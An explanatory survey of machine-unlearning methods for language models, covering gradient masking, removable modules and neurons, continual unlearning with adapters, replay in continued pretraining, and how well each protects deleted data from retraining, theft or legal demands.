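FlexOlmo needs data already divided by owner. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses doesn't have data divided this way, because text on the subject is scattered across the web. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to train one network on everything while controlling which weights each document can change. The developer reserves some weights for the unwanted subject and masks the gradients so that documents on that subject update only those weights. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights.

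Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version with Anthropic, called selective gradient masking. The older version blocks gradients as they flow back through the network, which disturbs the training of other weights and still lets some unwanted knowledge into the shared part. The newer one calculates every gradient normally and then discards those for the shared weights. It treats documents differently according to their labels:

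| Label | Reserved weights during the forward pass | Weights the document updates |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | On | Reserved only |
| Clearly another subject | Off | Shared only |
| Uncertain | On | All |

Switching the reserved weights off for some documents teaches the shared weights to work without them.

The method can tolerate missing labels because the reserved weights tend to absorb unlabelled text on the same subject. Suppose the loss on biology is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_s + \theta_r - 2)^2$, where the shared weight $\theta_s$ and the reserved weight $\theta_r$ both start at 0. Labelled biology articles move only $\theta_r$, to 2. The loss is then zero, so a later unlabelled article leaves $\theta_s$ at 0, and deleting $\theta_r$ returns the loss to 2. If the unlabelled article had come first, both weights would have moved to 1, and deleting $\theta_r$ would have raised the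 loss to only 0.5.

Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleted its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model performed in Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. A filter that missed the unlabelled text would have let the model learn from all of it.

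They then trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. Here the labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and many articles on other subjects contained some biology. Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either a filter that dropped every biology article or a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%.

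### How quickly the knowledge returns

Shilov and colleagues tested whether the biology knowledge was really gone by retraining the Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. They counted the steps until each model predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost that knowledge. A model edited after training with RMU, a common unlearning method, needed only 50 steps. The model trained with selective gradient masking needed 350, as did the one trained with the strict filter, and the one trained with the weaker filter needed 325.

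Some of this resistance may reflect a slightly weaker model. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge, and the two performed alike in the later stages of retraining. The method therefore works about as well as never showing the model the labelled articles, and still far better than RMU.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once by adding a small removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run produced a model with five usable versions, one with every module switched off and four with a single module switched on. Filtering needed a separate run for each version. The results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to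 5 billion parameters.

The removal score is the fraction of normal training an ordinary model would need to predict the text equally well, so a lower score means more was removed. With labels on only half the data, the modules scored 0.60 on removed subjects, while filtering and low-rank adapters both scored 0.85. With complete labels, adapters trained on top of a filtered model did about as well as the modules. A developer with reliable labels has little reason to use the modules, which are more complicated, unless it wants to switch on several subjects together, which made the adapters less accurate.

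These methods remove abilities, but privacy requests require something stricter, and neither method is exact. In the experiment with four subjects, Roland and colleagues let half of the batches on those subjects also update the shared weights. Selective gradient masking keeps labelled documents from updating the shared weights, but uncertain documents train those weights while the reserved part is switched on, so what the reserved part has learned can still influence the shared weights. Shilov and colleagues point out that removal also does not stop a user from pasting the missing information into a prompt.

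### Removing one article from six million

A separate module for every document would make a model impossibly large. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, avoid this by letting documents share removable neurons in different combinations. Each layer of their 1-billion-parameter model has 500 neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. When the model trains on a Wikipedia article, only 100 neurons from the pool are active along with the 500, chosen at random based on the article's title. Two articles share an average of 1.25 pool neurons per layer.

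Facts found in only one article collect in the 100 neurons selected for that article, where other articles rarely interfere. Facts that many articles repeat collect in the neurons that are always on. To forget an article, the operator stops using that selection. In tests on about six million articles, this removed facts unique to the article and kept facts that also appeared elsewhere, much as retraining did. Two standard methods that edit the trained weights damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

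The deletion also resisted retraining. In a separate experiment, Ghosal and colleagues switched off the neurons for the Harry Potter books and retrained the model on part of the text. The model relearned the rest no faster than one that had never seen the books, whereas ten steps of retraining undid a standard unlearning method.

However, the switched-off knowledge is still in the weights, so anyone who copies the model and knows an article's title can regenerate the selection of neurons and switch them back on. Ghosal and colleagues test only the switch, but they mention that the operator can instead set the article's neurons to zero permanently. Each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles, though, and 80 such deletions would remove about 63% of the pool.

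The operator must also define the units before training. If each mailbox is a unit, the company can switch off Anna's, but the model will probably retain a fact about her that appears in ten colleagues' mailboxes. The tests supplied the correct article along with each question, so a working system would also need a way to make the right selection for each prompt.

### Repeated requests without retained data

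A company that has already trained an ordinary language model can't use any of these designs without retraining it from scratch. It also faces a stream of removal requests, and the damage to the model accumulates with each one. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports that a single removal by a simple method had little effect on a model's other abilities, but accuracy on retained data fell rapidly after only 25 requests.

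Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, propose a method called O3, which needs only the data to be deleted. It freezes the original model and trains a low-rank adapter to answer questions about those data wrongly or with "I don't know". A separate detector estimates how closely each prompt resembles deleted text and sets a weight $w(x)$ between 0 and 1. The output of each adapted layer is

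$$h' = Wh + w(x)\,AB\,h,$$

where $W$ is the layer's original weight matrix, $h$ its input and $AB$ the adapter. For an unrelated prompt, $w(x)$ is close to 0 and the original model answers almost unchanged. This is how O3 preserves other abilities without any retained data.

All requests share one adapter, so a new request could interfere with earlier ones. Gao and colleagues add the penalty $\lVert (A^{t-1})^\top A^t \rVert^2$, which pushes the adapter for request $t$ towards directions the previous one did not use. If the earlier direction was (1, 0), the penalty is 0.36 for a new direction of (0.6, 0.8) and zero for (0, 1). In a test on sorting customer requests by purpose, adding the penalty raised accuracy on retained categories from 21.8% to 97.0%.

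Gao and colleagues also tested O3 on a longer series of deletion requests, each covering two invented authors. They first taught a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about these authors. They then compared O3 with SOPO, a method that retrains the whole model to refuse and uses retained data to limit the damage.

| Accuracy on deleted / retained authors (%) | SOPO | O3 |
|---|---|---|
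| After one request | 25.0 / 84.2 | 14.5 / 85.7 |
| After three | 38.8 / 80.9 | 17.5 / 85.5 |
| After five | 56.6 / 75.2 | 19.2 / 85.2 |

O3's performance stayed almost level, while SOPO forgot less and did more damage with each deletion request. The scores on deleted authors are about as low as this test can show, since a model that produced nonsense after another method was applied scored 19.0% on retained authors. O3 did worse on the customer requests, still identifying 40.6% of the deleted examples correctly after three deletions.

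Gao and colleagues also retrained the models on related science questions after deleting four school subjects. Accuracy on the deleted subjects rose from 14.0% to 17.7% with O3 and from 27.9% to 58.2% with SOPO. But an attacker with O3's files can restore the original model without retraining by setting $w(x)$ to zero.

The detector makes this worse because it compares each prompt with the individual texts it was trained on. The operator therefore has to keep feature vectors for most of the material that people asked to have deleted. Someone who stole the system would get the original model along with vectors that help locate its most sensitive contents.

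Gao and colleagues defend blocking answers from outside the model. They argue that customers of a closed model can't tell which version a company runs, even after exact deletion, and that cryptographic proofs could show that every answer came through the blocked system. That is a reasonable answer to customers who worry about what the model will tell others, but blocking doesn't help against theft and would hardly satisfy a regulator who had ordered the company to erase the data. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly objects to methods that keep the initial model for reference, and considers keeping it a violation of the right to be forgotten. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes another method that handles repeated requests without storing training data.

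### Replay in continued pretraining

Developers often update a language model by training it further on new text, called continued pretraining. Most still mix in old data, a method known as rehearsal or replay. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes rehearsal as widely used at this stage and often effective, and *Replay on Demand* (2026) shows that researchers are still refining it.

Training a model further on new data alone can make it lose earlier knowledge. When Shi and colleagues trained their public model further on code alone, its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 55.9 to 29.5. Including a little old data can prevent much of this loss. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) measured how well models retained the facts in one set of biographies while learning another. The models kept a substantial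 amount of the old knowledge even when only 10% of the data was replayed.

Replay can use public text instead of a private store. *DACP* (2025) adapted a model to summarising phone conversations by mixing 25 billion tokens from that field with 25 billion from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages. The company could do the same with its email model. Public text would help the model keep its general knowledge of English, but not what it had learned from last year's emails.

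### When the developer keeps the corpus

According to the security argument, thieves and courts can't obtain examples that nobody has stored. This argument fails for most language models because developers tend to keep their training data. OpenAI said in the copyright case that it had only ever deleted two of its training datasets. If the corpus remains on the developer's servers, neither training without replay nor removing a module protects the people whose data is in it.

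The argument for not storing past training data does hold for data that the developer never receives. With FlexOlmo, a break-in at the developer exposes the experts but not the documents they were trained on, though an attacker may recover a small share of the text from the experts. Each owner still has to protect its own copy. A court could order an owner to produce its records, but it couldn't get them from the developer.

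Removal also protects against people who have access to the model but not to the training corpus. A developer that publishes its weights can delete a virology module first, so that anyone who downloads the model has to get that knowledge from other sources. This works only if the published weights no longer contain the knowledge. O3 and switching off selected neurons restrict what customers can get through a website, but they offer no protection once the weights are public.

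Keeping the corpus makes exact retraining and audits possible, and the developer can search it for other documents that mention Anna. But the developer must then delete those documents from the corpus too, or the next model will be trained on them.

For its email model, the company could let each department keep its own mailboxes, train a small expert model on them, and retrain that expert whenever someone's messages must be removed. The company should keep the emails out of the shared public model because that is the only part it can't afford to retrain.
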